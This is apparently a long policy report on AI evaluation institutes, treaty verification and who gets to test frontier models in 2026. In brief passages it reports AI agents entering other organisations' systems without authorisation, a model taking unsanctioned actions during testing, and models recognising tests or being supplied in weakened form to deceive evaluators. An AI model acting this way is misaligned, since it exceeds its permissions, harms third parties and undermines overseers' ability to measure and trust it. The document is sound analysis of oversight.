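Critics worry that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, sees a wider shift in which the administration treats model safety as a matter for national security officials, who decide in secret. Trump's choice of Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead his new Super Intelligence Force fits that description.

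So far there is better evidence that the centre has lost independence than that it has gained anything in return. The White House has removed a director, and officials there have reportedly stopped the centre's reports and had an announcement withdrawn. The hoped-for gains have not yet appeared, and the budget was still $10 million in November. The British institute is also close to ministers, but in 2026 it published results for named American models, which outsiders can check. With the American centre, outsiders have to trust an office that reports informally to officials who have already told it to keep quiet.

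Complete independence from government may be too much to expect of any national institute. An American centre under White House direction could still serve as the American inspector in the rival pair that Scher and colleagues propose. But it would be a poor choice as the sole judge of American models, which is roughly the role it would have if the institutes recognised one another's results.

### Power without a rule

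The American government has shown that it can keep a leading model from users, which the British government has not done. This should count in favour of using the centre as an inspector, because a finding could lead to action within days. But in the Anthropic case the action did not depend on the centre's finding, and nobody in the federal government or the companies has a legal duty to heed its results. A treaty needs a government that acts when, and only when, the evidence meets an agreed threshold. Otherwise the other parties could not tell whether the United States had stopped a model because it was dangerous or because its maker was out of favour.

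Congress could supply the missing rule. In their August letter, the five senators asked for a framework in law. Senators from both parties have since written to Clayton and Kratsios. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, call for a comprehensive approach to AI safety. The centre already has modest leverage because it has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, evaluate AI before purchase. A company could lose a customer after a bad result, but the result would not keep its model off the market.

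The centre's access to models is probably as good as any member's, because OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since the Biden administration and other large developers have agreed to tests. Developers still grant that access voluntarily, and it has produced few public results. According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none. The centre may have found fewer, or it may have reported them only within government.

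The centre's published work is good on comparability. Its GLM-5.2 report describes the methods in appendices, gives margins of error, and places models on a common scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves half the tasks, a model 400 points above it would solve about 91%. Another institute could examine and dispute such a calculation, but it could not do this with the NSA's classified benchmark. Shifting testing to the security agencies therefore makes American results less useful to a treaty, even if the tests themselves improve.

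Detection is the only requirement that closer ties with those agencies might help the centre meet. The centre is not tasked with looking for undeclared models. But Baker and colleagues count national intelligence among their six layers of verification, and the centre now works with the officials who receive it. The centre is also in the same department, Commerce, as the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of advanced chips. An inspector that could combine export records, intelligence and model tests would be better able to find a hidden project than any institute is today, although the United States would be reluctant to show other countries how it had found one.

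## The network's new name and its turn to measurement

In early December 2025 the American centre hosted the network's members in San Diego, alongside NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences. The members removed "safety" from the network's name and made Britain its coordinator. Since then the network has worked mainly on guidance for people who test AI models.

### The San Diego meeting

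In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published on 9 December, the members promised to "re-double their shared focus" on the science of measurement and evaluation. Officials said the new name reflected the network's long-term priorities and the need for measurement methods to keep pace with AI development. Narayan, the British AI minister, said the network's mission was to make trust "the foundation of progress". The government expected trust to bring adoption and growth, as it had when it renamed the British institute.

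None of this explains why the network dropped the word "safety" from its name, a change MLex put in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The British and American institutes had already dropped the word from their own names, and the American government probably found it awkward to host a network that kept it.

Britain is the network's coordinator, a more modest title than chair, which the United States took at the launch. A coordinator helps shape the common work, but the announcement gives it no power to direct other members.

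The two governments also describe the network differently. NIST, the American agency, says in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that its centre takes part to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that the centre will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests". Every government pursues its interests in such a group, though most would say so less bluntly. But a treaty on superintelligence would need China's signature, and China is presumably one of the authoritarian influences that the centre means to counter.

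### What the members kept and dropped

The 2024 mission statement set four priorities, and the launch meeting added work on synthetic content and risk assessment. The table compares these tasks with the 2025 announcement and the members' work since then.

| Task | At the launch in 2024 | Since December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI | A priority | Kept for capabilities; the announcement does not mention risks |
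| Common testing practice | A priority, perhaps with joint exercises | Kept, and now the main task; guidance published, but apparently no new joint exercise |
| Shared approaches to interpreting results | A priority | Outside the scope of the 2026 guidance |
| Including countries at all levels of development | A priority | Not in the announcement; members still want tests in different languages and cultures |
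| Synthetic content | A focus of the meeting, with over $11 million in pledges | Not in the announcement or the guidance |
| Risk assessment | A joint statement | Not in the announcement; members disagree on whether tests need a theory of harm |
| Help for outside testers | Not a priority of its own | Added, as the purpose of the guidance |

The press release does not formally define the network's mandate, so work it leaves out may still be going on. Some pairs of members have also continued joint testing. Singapore and South Korea have tested agents together, and Britain and the United States assessed Kimi K3. But the members' later publications mostly follow the pattern in the table, with continued work on how to obtain a reliable score and much less on what a government should conclude from it.

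### Eight agreements and five open questions

In February 2026 the members published what they had agreed in San Diego. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points. Evaluators should:

- decide what they are testing for before they start
- report their methods openly enough for others to repeat the test
- choose between measuring a model's best performance and its performance in ordinary use
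- check the quality of their results even when money is short
- describe each evaluation separately, including the elicitation
- make the main findings clear to people who aren't specialists
- state their uncertainty and test under realistic conditions
- take different languages and cultures into account.

Few researchers would object to any of the February principles, which helps explain how ten governments agreed on them. They would still be useful to a treaty body. For example, they would have required each institute in the 2024 pilot to describe the elicitation methods it used to get its score.

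The members' five open questions are closer to the problems an inspector would face. They had not settled how to choose what to test, what information to share, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a complete AI product as well as the model inside it. They also disagreed on whether every evaluation needs a "risk model", a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. Some attendees pointed out that a score on a public benchmark often measures no risk. Such a score is acceptable if a company only wants to pick the better of two models, but a treaty needs a risk model to justify drawing the line at one score rather than another.

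### The guidance of July 2026

The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning (6–11 July; AIhub, 2026). Industry leaders and civil society organisations joined them. The network released its first guidance document, *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), at the same time.

The members wrote the guidance for "third-party evaluators", outside organisations that test models for businesses and governments. The members assume that these clients want to know how best to adopt AI. The guidance covers automated evaluations, in which a program, often another language model, grades the answers, and it deals only with tests that already exist. It builds on draft guidance from NIST, so the Americans supplied much of the groundwork.

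**Objectives.** Evaluators first decide why they are testing. They then define the "construct", the ability they want to measure, and check that the test measures it. Suppose again that a treaty forbids models able to guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. The construct is how much the model would help such a person. A microbiology quiz measures related knowledge, so the evaluators would have to show how closely a good score predicts successful help. They should also check the questions by hand, and avoid tests on which all strong models score near the top or which developers may have used in training.

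When comparing models, the members treat grading answers separately from producing them. Graders should always apply the same criteria, because otherwise a difference between two models' scores may only reflect a difference between judges. Prompts and settings can vary if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best, since a prompt that suits one model may not suit another.

This partly resolves the dilemma over official settings. If a treaty fixed every setting, scores would be comparable but might be too low. It could instead fix the tasks and the grading and let each institute prompt the model as skilfully as it can. The institutes would still differ in skill, but differences in grading could no longer explain a gap between their results.

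Evaluators also need to agree on how to count repeated attempts. Take a model that solves each task in a test on one attempt in five, and give it ten attempts at each:

- Average over all attempts: 20%
- Share of tasks solved at least once: 1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

Both figures are correct. The first describes what a user can expect from a single try, and the second describes what a criminal could get by trying repeatedly. The members leave the choice of figure to the evaluator, who must document it. A treaty with a numerical limit would have to specify which figure the limit applies to.

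**Elicitation.** The members warn that evaluators can overestimate a model's abilities as well as underestimate them. If evaluators try 50 prompts on a set of questions and report the best result on the same questions, some of the improvement is luck. To avoid this, they use two to five of the questions to get a feel for the model, 70–80% to improve the prompts, and the remaining 20–30% for the reported score. They should not look at the last group until they have finished all adjustments.

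The precaution costs precision. In the earlier example of a treaty test with 200 tasks and a limit of 45%, a quarter of the tasks leaves 50 for the official score:

- All 200 tasks: 1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 200) = a margin of 6.9 percentage points
- 50 tasks: 1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 50) = a margin of 13.8 percentage points

The treaty body would need 800 tasks to get back to about seven points. The members call their percentages a rule of thumb, and with a large set evaluators could use a smaller share for tuning. An inspector could also improve its prompts on old tasks and save the new ones for the official test.

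Evaluators should start with small runs to catch faults, then keep a complete record of every run, including the automated judge's work. They should note the exact versions of the model and test code, who supplied the model, all the settings, and whether safeguards were on. Records like these let the teams in the pilot explain why their mathematics scores differed.

The members advise evaluators to search these logs for cheating and for signs that a model has recognised the test. They also recommend checking whether the model is running in a weakened state, which can happen when a supplier compresses it to save money. To do this, they suggest comparing the results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large difference.

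That works if the weakening is an accident, but a developer trying to stay under a treaty limit could publish low scores and supply a weakened model that matches them. An inspector would need separate proof, of the kind Scher and Thiergart describe, that the model under test is the one the developer uses. The network's guidance suits a client who buys a test, and the network had no reason to plan for a developer trying to deceive the tester.

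The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) repeats the guidance's exclusions for Australian readers: attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, expert assessments, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of human uplift, and long tests under open, realistic conditions. The guidance also doesn't cover how to build a new test or interpret a result. Zero Energy, the British institute's new test of agents, is therefore outside its scope both because it is new and because it tests agents, although many of the same practices apply. Automated tests are a reasonable place to begin, because new evaluators will probably start with them and the members intend to turn to agents next, but the guidance covers the part of testing that a treaty on dangerous models would need least.

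### Papers from Singapore, France and Canada

Several members addressed the open questions from February in their own papers. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) covers the difference between a model and the product around it, which may include filters, a search function and tools. For example, a model that invents facts may invent a refund policy when used in a customer-service system. The evaluator should therefore test the product as people use it, with all its filters and connections.

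A treaty would need to say whether it limits models or systems. Inspectors should test the system with its safeguards if the concern is what the public can do with a released product, and the model without them if the concern is what a thief or the developer's own government could do. The Singaporean institute acknowledges that results for systems are hard to compare, because each depends on its setting. To decide what counts as a pass, it suggests that evaluators can name failures that are unacceptable however well the system does otherwise, or compare the system with an earlier version, a similar system or a human. The first approach is closer to what a treaty on weapons would require. But if a single failure is enough to fail the test, a system tested for longer is more likely to fail, so the treaty would also have to fix the number of attempts.

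UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) includes advice from the French institute, INESIA, for evaluators who are short of time, computing power or experts. INESIA advises them to establish first which decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. They can then begin with a light test and go deeper only if it finds something. This is close to Righetti's advice to start from the decision a government may have to make, and it would suit a treaty inspector with a budget like the American centre's. An inspector would have to keep its choice of light tests secret, though, or developers would prepare only for those.

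The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* is the paper most relevant to inspection. It recommends as much openness as possible by default, with evaluators publishing their purpose, their methods, the model's version and settings, the limits of the results and any conflict of interest. Disclosing conflicts of interest would be awkward for the British institute, because its government has a partnership with Anthropic.

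The Canadian institute then lists what evaluators should hold back:

- questions and answers that contain dangerous information, such as how to make a weapon
- methods that got past a model's safeguards
- a large part of any test set, because developers can train on published questions, even by accident.

The paper proposes different levels of detail for three audiences. The public should be able to understand the result without learning how to misuse the model. Developers may need every detail of a weakness to repair it. "Trusted actors" such as governments and oversight bodies would receive an intermediate level of detail, and the paper names the network's members as possible recipients of results on how to break safeguards. Thurnherr is more restrictive and would for now keep test results on unreleased models from the network. The Canadian institute doesn't describe how a transfer would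 work, and says that the rules will depend on who receives the information.

A treaty inspector would face the same choice with more at stake. Suppose it finds a model too dangerous and asks a government to stop the developer. The government will want to see the evidence, and so will the other parties, who may suspect the inspector of helping a competitor. If the evidence is a set of working instructions for a biological weapon, the inspector can't share it. The Canadian alternative is to explain how the testers built and checked the dataset and add similar but harmless examples. Friendly governments might accept that, but a rival accused of a breach probably would not.

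The inspector could instead have experts from both sides examine the material together in a secure room, without taking copies. That fits Scher and colleagues' idea of paired American and Chinese inspectors, and each government would rely on its own expert's word. It is also harder to keep test questions from developers than from the public, because if the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer receives every question the inspector asks.

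### Whether the network gave up its purpose

Critics could read all this as a retreat. Governments founded the institutes because they feared what advanced AI might do, and the network now helps companies choose products. Before the San Francisco meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, urged the members to seek consensus on safety practices, especially on safety frameworks, in which a company states what it will do if its models become dangerous. Such a consensus could have led to a treaty, since it would have linked test results to actions. The 2026 guidance does not cover safety frameworks and excludes even the interpretation of scores.

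The 2024 record weakens this reading. The founders gave the network no powers and no part in any treaty, and the Seoul Statement already described its purpose as advancing a science. The members have mostly lost a topic of discussion rather than a function. The tests that matter most to a treaty, such as Zero Energy, belong to national institutes and have continued under other names.

The narrower programme may also have kept the United States in. After taking little part in the later joint exercises, it hosted the San Diego meeting, and its draft became a basis for the guidance. A network without the country where most of the leading developers work would be of little use to a treaty. But the narrower programme left members without an obvious place to agree on what level of danger should lead to action, and a treaty would need that agreement as much as it needs good measurement.

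### The precedent of the seismic experts

The more hopeful reading is that governments must agree on how to measure before they can agree on limits, so technical work that looks like a retreat may be preparation for those limits. The best precedent is the group of scientific experts that the disarmament conference in Geneva set up in 1976 to study how countries could work together to detect underground nuclear explosions. The group, which had members from both sides of the Cold War, designed a worldwide exchange of earthquake data and tested it in 1984 and 1991, with stations in more than 30 countries each time. A third trial began in 1995 and developed into the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996.

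For much of that time governments were not negotiating a ban. Talks between the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain ended in 1980, and the Geneva conference began negotiating only in 1994. It could then draw on nearly two decades of shared technical work, and it finished the treaty in under three years. The experts had concentrated on collecting and comparing data, and the treaty still leaves governments to judge whether an event was a nuclear test. Given that precedent, the network's decision to leave out the interpretation of results looks less like a concession.

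In the nuclear test treaties, agreement on measurement did not always come first. In 1963 the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons before they had agreed on how to measure an explosion's yield from a distance.

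The result was a long dispute. Seismologists estimate the size, or yield, of an explosion from its magnitude, which rises by roughly 0.75 for every tenfold increase in yield. The Americans had calibrated their method at their own test site in Nevada, where the rock deep underground weakens seismic waves more than it does beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. Say that the difference adds 0.35 to the magnitude of a Soviet test:

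- Error in the estimated yield: 10^(0.35 ÷ 0.75) ≈ 2.9 times
- Apparent yield of a legal 150-kiloton test: about 440 kilotons

So a Soviet test within the limit could look like a gross violation. The United States accused the Soviet Union of probable breaches in the 1980s, while many seismologists thought the calibration was wrong. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's site, and the treaty came into force in 1990 with new rules for verification. This history is the strongest support for the network's present work. In the pilot, two institutes' scores for the same model differed by nine points, which is a similar problem. Friendly governments should solve it before it leads rival governments to accuse each other.

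The comparison fails in other ways. The Soviet and American experts sat in the same group and exchanged data in the same trials, so each government learned to trust a system that its rival had helped to design. The network has no member that the others regard as a rival, and one of its members participates partly to counter authoritarian influence. If its ten members agreed, China would learn how they measure AI but would have little reason to accept the result.

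The objects of measurement also differ. An underground explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, so a foreign station can record it without the tester's permission, but a model on a server gives off no such signal. The chips and power supplies behind a large training run are easier to notice from outside. The equivalent of the seismic trials would therefore be tests of the sensors, network taps and logs that Baker and colleagues describe, with American and Chinese engineers taking part, but the network does not work on these.

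A kiloton also meant the same in 1996 as in 1976, but an AI test can lose its value within months, as Zero Energy did. The network would therefore have to keep agreeing on new methods, whereas the seismic group could spend twenty years refining one.

The test-ban treaty is still not in force because several of the 44 named countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Its monitoring stations operate anyway, and they recorded all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. But inspectors have no right to visit a suspected test site until the treaty enters into force.

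## The American hold on British access to new models, 2026

The British institute already needed a developer's consent to test an unreleased model, and in September 2026 it became clear that the American government could also influence its access. Anthropic released a model without giving it to the institute, and the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back new models until American agencies had reviewed them. By mid-October the White House had reportedly dropped the request.

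### Restrictions over the summer

Earlier in the year Britain had unusually good access. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

That month the American government temporarily barred all foreign nationals from using the two models. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report, says the government acted after learning of a way to bypass the models' safeguards, and that Anthropic withdrew its most advanced models from the world market for several weeks. The European Commission responded that such measures should not discriminate against partners.

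On 25 June the White House went further and intervened before a model's release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which relied on one unnamed source, reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. One was the Office of the National Cyber Director, headed by Sean Cairncross, who had reportedly told the American institute to stop publishing its assessments. The Commerce Department had issued the ban on Anthropic's models, and KEYT reported that the companies were confused about which agency was in charge.

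The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that by August developers needed explicit government approval for the lists of partners allowed to use their most powerful hacking models. A White House official told CNBC that the government did not approve releases and that companies took part voluntarily. The Financial Times reported that month that British officials were worried about losing access and that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of what the loss would mean.

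### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, only to approved American organisations. It described the model as its most advanced for the life sciences and cybersecurity, two of the subjects the British institute tests. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says Anthropic left the institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time.

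The press treated this as a decision about Britain. In *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, Ruberry (2026) wrote that Anthropic had declined to submit the model. In *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Ticong (2026) described concern in Whitehall and at the institute. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, gave a broader explanation that month in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. He wrote that, according to Anthropic, "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model".

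His explanation matters because Anthropic might have had a reason to be wary of the institute. In the July accident, its Mythos 5 model took most of the unsanctioned actions while in the institute's care. But wariness of the institute would not explain why Anthropic also withheld the new model from everyone else abroad.

De Zoete also told Byrne that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and could still test "a range of models" representing jumps in ability across the industry. That range did not include every model, and the institute did not choose which one it missed.

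Byrne (2026) complained in a letter of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, that the parliamentary committee had asked the institute for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for an answer. He wanted the meeting for an inquiry into AI and work, and did not mention Mythos 5.1.

### The request from the White House

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the British institute until the American government had tested them. According to Mint, a senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to review the models and make sure American systems were secure before partners received them. The official added that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

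The security argument is reasonable. If a model can break into well-defended networks, a government will want to fix the weaknesses in its own networks before anyone else uses the model. Each additional tester also adds to the risk that the model leaks.

The claim about "every" model is harder to accept. The institute had tested Mythos and Fable before their release, and it tested GPT-6 Astra in the weeks before Politico's report. Perhaps American agencies had finished testing each model first, and Britain had not disclosed this. But in June Axios described the request about GPT-5.6 as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release, so any settled policy was probably only a few months old. Bloomberg, in a report carried by Business Standard, called the request a change of policy.

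The news was awkward for the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had spent that week at the United Nations in New York promoting the institute for a leading role in AI safety and Britain as an "honest broker" between countries. Trump dismissed the idea of worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". The British government said it worked closely with the United States and with both companies, but did not say whether the institute had lost access to anything.

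### The reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request. The next day Narayan, the British AI minister, announced in a speech at Imperial College London that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. He named only one, Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him as saying that Britain had worked for weeks with the American government and the developers "to retain access". He mentioned talks at the United Nations and a gathering of AI developers King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. The word "retain" suggests that Britain never lost access, and The Indian Express notes that ministers have never confirmed a loss beyond Mythos 5.1.

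Bloomberg's reporter pressed Narayan on how long the arrangement would last. According to NDTV Profit, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but that he was very confident the institute would be able to test the latest generation of models. None of these reports mentions published terms.

### What is on the record

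The main claims about the episode have very different support:

| Claim | Who supports it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1 before release | De Zoete, by name | Confirmed |
| The institute tested GPT-6 Astra before release | De Zoete, by name, and the Cabinet Office | Confirmed |
| The White House asked two developers to hold back new models | Two unnamed people in Politico and an unnamed British official in Bloomberg | Very likely |
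| The request was the reason Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 | Suspicion among some British officials | Unconfirmed |
| The White House withdrew the request | The Telegraph, with support from Narayan's announcement | Very likely |
| The institute tested a later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, before release | OpenAI | Confirmed |

The fourth claim is not settled, though some reports treat it as if it were. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says that the request led Anthropic to stop British officials from reviewing Mythos 5.1. That may be right, since Anthropic said in early September that it was coordinating with the American government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible. It would hardly have needed to do so if it had chosen the limit itself. But Anthropic declined to comment on the institute, and nobody has said publicly when the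 White House made its request.

It is also unclear how many models the institute missed, but Mythos 5.1 is the only confirmed case. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro suggested that the institute would not get these either, but neither company had answered the publication's questions.

The evidence that access returned is strongest for OpenAI. TRT Haber reports that the company said the institute had tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. The October announcements gave little evidence about Anthropic, since Narayan named none of its models. The institute's published results on Zero Energy cover only OpenAI's models, though according to RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026) it plans to test other companies' models.

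### The other members of the network

Britain appears to have been the only foreign member of the network that routinely tested American models before release. The American ban in June affected citizens of every other member country, but the reports on the September request mention only the British institute.

The European Union came closest. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos in late May, and the two sides negotiated its type and scope for months, hindered by the American restrictions. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September but would not get Mythos 5.1. The EU's representative in the network is the Commission's AI Office, not ENISA. ENISA also received the model months after Anthropic first introduced it, so it was not testing before release.

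The reversal seems to have helped only Britain. NDTV Profit calls the result "preferential access" for the British institute. The network's other members would still have to wait, ask the developers or rely on British and American findings, even though they face the same risks. In the week of Politico's report, the Australian prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had accessed files on a government website without permission.

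### Two permissions

The institute needed a developer willing to share its model and an American government willing to allow it, and neither had a legal duty to agree. The White House needed only to make a request, which Anthropic had good reason to treat as an instruction because the same government had shut it out of foreign markets three months earlier.

An institute's good relations with developers therefore do not guarantee access to their models. De Zoete could truthfully tell Parliament that his staff spoke to Anthropic every day, but they still did not get the model. A treaty inspector would need a right of access that binds the developer's government as well as the developer.

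British officials played down the episode, and the public learned of it mainly through leaks to newspapers. This was understandable, since Narayan was trying to get the decision reversed and a public quarrel might have ruined his chances. But a treaty inspector must report a refusal immediately, because the other parties need to know that nobody is checking. An institute that depends on the inspected country's favour has a strong incentive to keep quiet.

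Britain also had little to withhold in return. It has no major AI developer of its own, and the £1.6 billion that the minister in the Lords said it was investing in AI firms and hardware will not soon change that. Under a treaty, the United States and China could each answer a refusal by refusing in turn, since each has models that the other wants to inspect. Mutual access between rivals might therefore be more reliable than access granted as a favour to an ally, although it could also collapse faster once one side refused.

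### How much the quick return of access proves

The episode could also be seen as reassuring, since the two allies discussed their disagreement and the institute was soon testing models again. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

Those 17 days run from Politico's report to the Telegraph's, and the request may be older than both. The gap was 40 days counting from the release of Mythos 5.1, and the institute may still not have received that model by then. Either period is long for AI testing. If the institute had received GPT-6.2 Astra 17 days later, its four-day test would have started on 27 November, when the public was already using the model.

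Britain also regained access through ministers' lobbying and a royal gathering, and no procedure required anyone to restore it. Such informal help can work between Britain and the United States, but a Chinese inspector shut out by the White House could not count on it.

### What a treaty would have to settle

The episode is weak evidence about how a treaty would work, because there was no treaty and nobody broke a promise in September. If the United States had agreed to let foreign inspectors test its models, a refusal would have been a breach, and the other parties could have treated it as evidence that something was wrong, as Baker and colleagues suggest. This is a good argument for writing access into a treaty rather than simply giving the present network more tasks.

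However, American negotiators would probably ask for the right to examine new models first. The official argued that the United States should secure its own systems before partners see a model, and that argument gets stronger as models become more dangerous. The negotiators could cite the 30-day review in the June executive order.

Suppose that a treaty copied this rule, with release on day 30, and let foreign inspectors in only after the American review. Suppose also that their main test took four days, like the British test of GPT-6.2 Astra:

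- If the American review took 20 days, the inspectors would finish on day 24, six days before the release.
- If it took all 30 days, they would finish on day 34, four days after the release.

In the second case, the treaty would still give inspectors access to every model, but their findings would come too late to stop a release. A treaty could avoid this by setting a deadline for foreign access, or by forbidding release until the inspectors had finished. It could also have both countries' inspectors test the model together from the first day, as in the paired approvals that Scher and colleagues propose for training runs. Joint testing is the most robust option, because neither government could use its own review to delay the other's. But the United States would have to show a rival its most dangerous models before it had finished securing its own systems, and in September it was reluctant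 to do that even for Britain.

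## The European Commission's legal power to inspect models

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been legally able to require a developer to open a model for testing, a power the British and American institutes lack. It comes from the AI Act, the general law on artificial intelligence that the European Union adopted in 2024. The Commission's AI Office, which represents the EU in the network, enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents. Before the power took effect, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, said that access to models "will become mandatory" where necessary, according to Agence Europe.

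### What the Commission can demand

The strictest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that they will. They must then deal with dangers including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (SCAI, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*).

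Four articles of the 2024 text set out the inspection and penalty powers.

Developers must keep technical records of each model, including how they developed it, and hand them over if the Commission requests them under Article 91. National authorities can ask the AI Office to request information for them, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A request to a developer must include its purpose, a deadline and a warning of possible fines.

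Under Article 92, the AI Office can test a model itself if the documents don't show whether the developer complies, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can ask for access through an API (an interface that lets other programs use the model) or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention the model's weights, so a developer might refuse to hand them over, but the wording seems broad enough for the grey-box access that Scholefield and colleagues recommend.

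The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests, including members of a scientific panel that advises it. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the panel has 60 members. Most work in academia, and all have signed confidentiality declarations, according to the European Commission. The panel can also alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, and such an alert is one of the grounds for an evaluation.

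Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

**Article 101: fines.** A developer that breaks the rules, gives misleading answers, refuses access or ignores a measure risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. For a larger company:

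- Turnover of €20 billion: 0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million
- The same fine in days of sales: 0.03 × 365 ≈ 11 days
- If sales have tripled since the previous year: 11 ÷ 3 ≈ 4 days

A developer in a race might accept the loss of four days' sales, so the Commission's power to take a model off the European market is probably the stronger threat. The Commission does impose large fines on American companies, such as the €890 million it fined Google in July under a different law (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026).

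The Commission's powers are closer to what a treaty inspector needs than those the US government has used. The Commission has to act under a stated article, and a developer can challenge a fine in the EU's court, whereas the US government kept Anthropic's models from foreigners without a published test or procedure.

### Whether other members have similar powers

Britain and the United States rely on voluntary access. South Korea's legal power probably comes closest to the Commission's. Under a law in force since January 2026, its science ministry can demand documents and send officials into a company it suspects of a violation. But the ministry holds this power, not the Korean institute. The highest fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Japan's 2025 law lets the government investigate and advise, but has no penalties.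 Australia and Canada each set aside plans for binding AI rules in 2025. The Commission therefore appears to be the only network member that can impose a serious penalty on a company that refuses access to a model.

### What the Commission has used so far

The AI Office sent its first requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that one set, on safety, went to about 10 companies with the most advanced models, and the other, on copyright and training data, went to about 20. Mondaq puts the second group at more than 30. Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and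 some Chinese companies were among the recipients.

It's unclear whether the companies had to answer. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but Mätzler reports that these were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's parallel rules for AI systems, according to Mondaq, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it replies with incorrect or misleading information. For models, Article 101 provides for a fine for not complying with a request and makes no exception for simple requests.

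The safety questions covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. They came after a summer in which agents being tested had repeatedly got into other people's systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model entered the systems of three organisations.

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over these incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites Euronews as saying that both companies had first supplied documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient. "Investigating" may be too strong, because Virkkunen said in November that first steps are always requests for information and that it was "also possible" to open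 investigations. This suggests that the Commission had not yet formally opened one.

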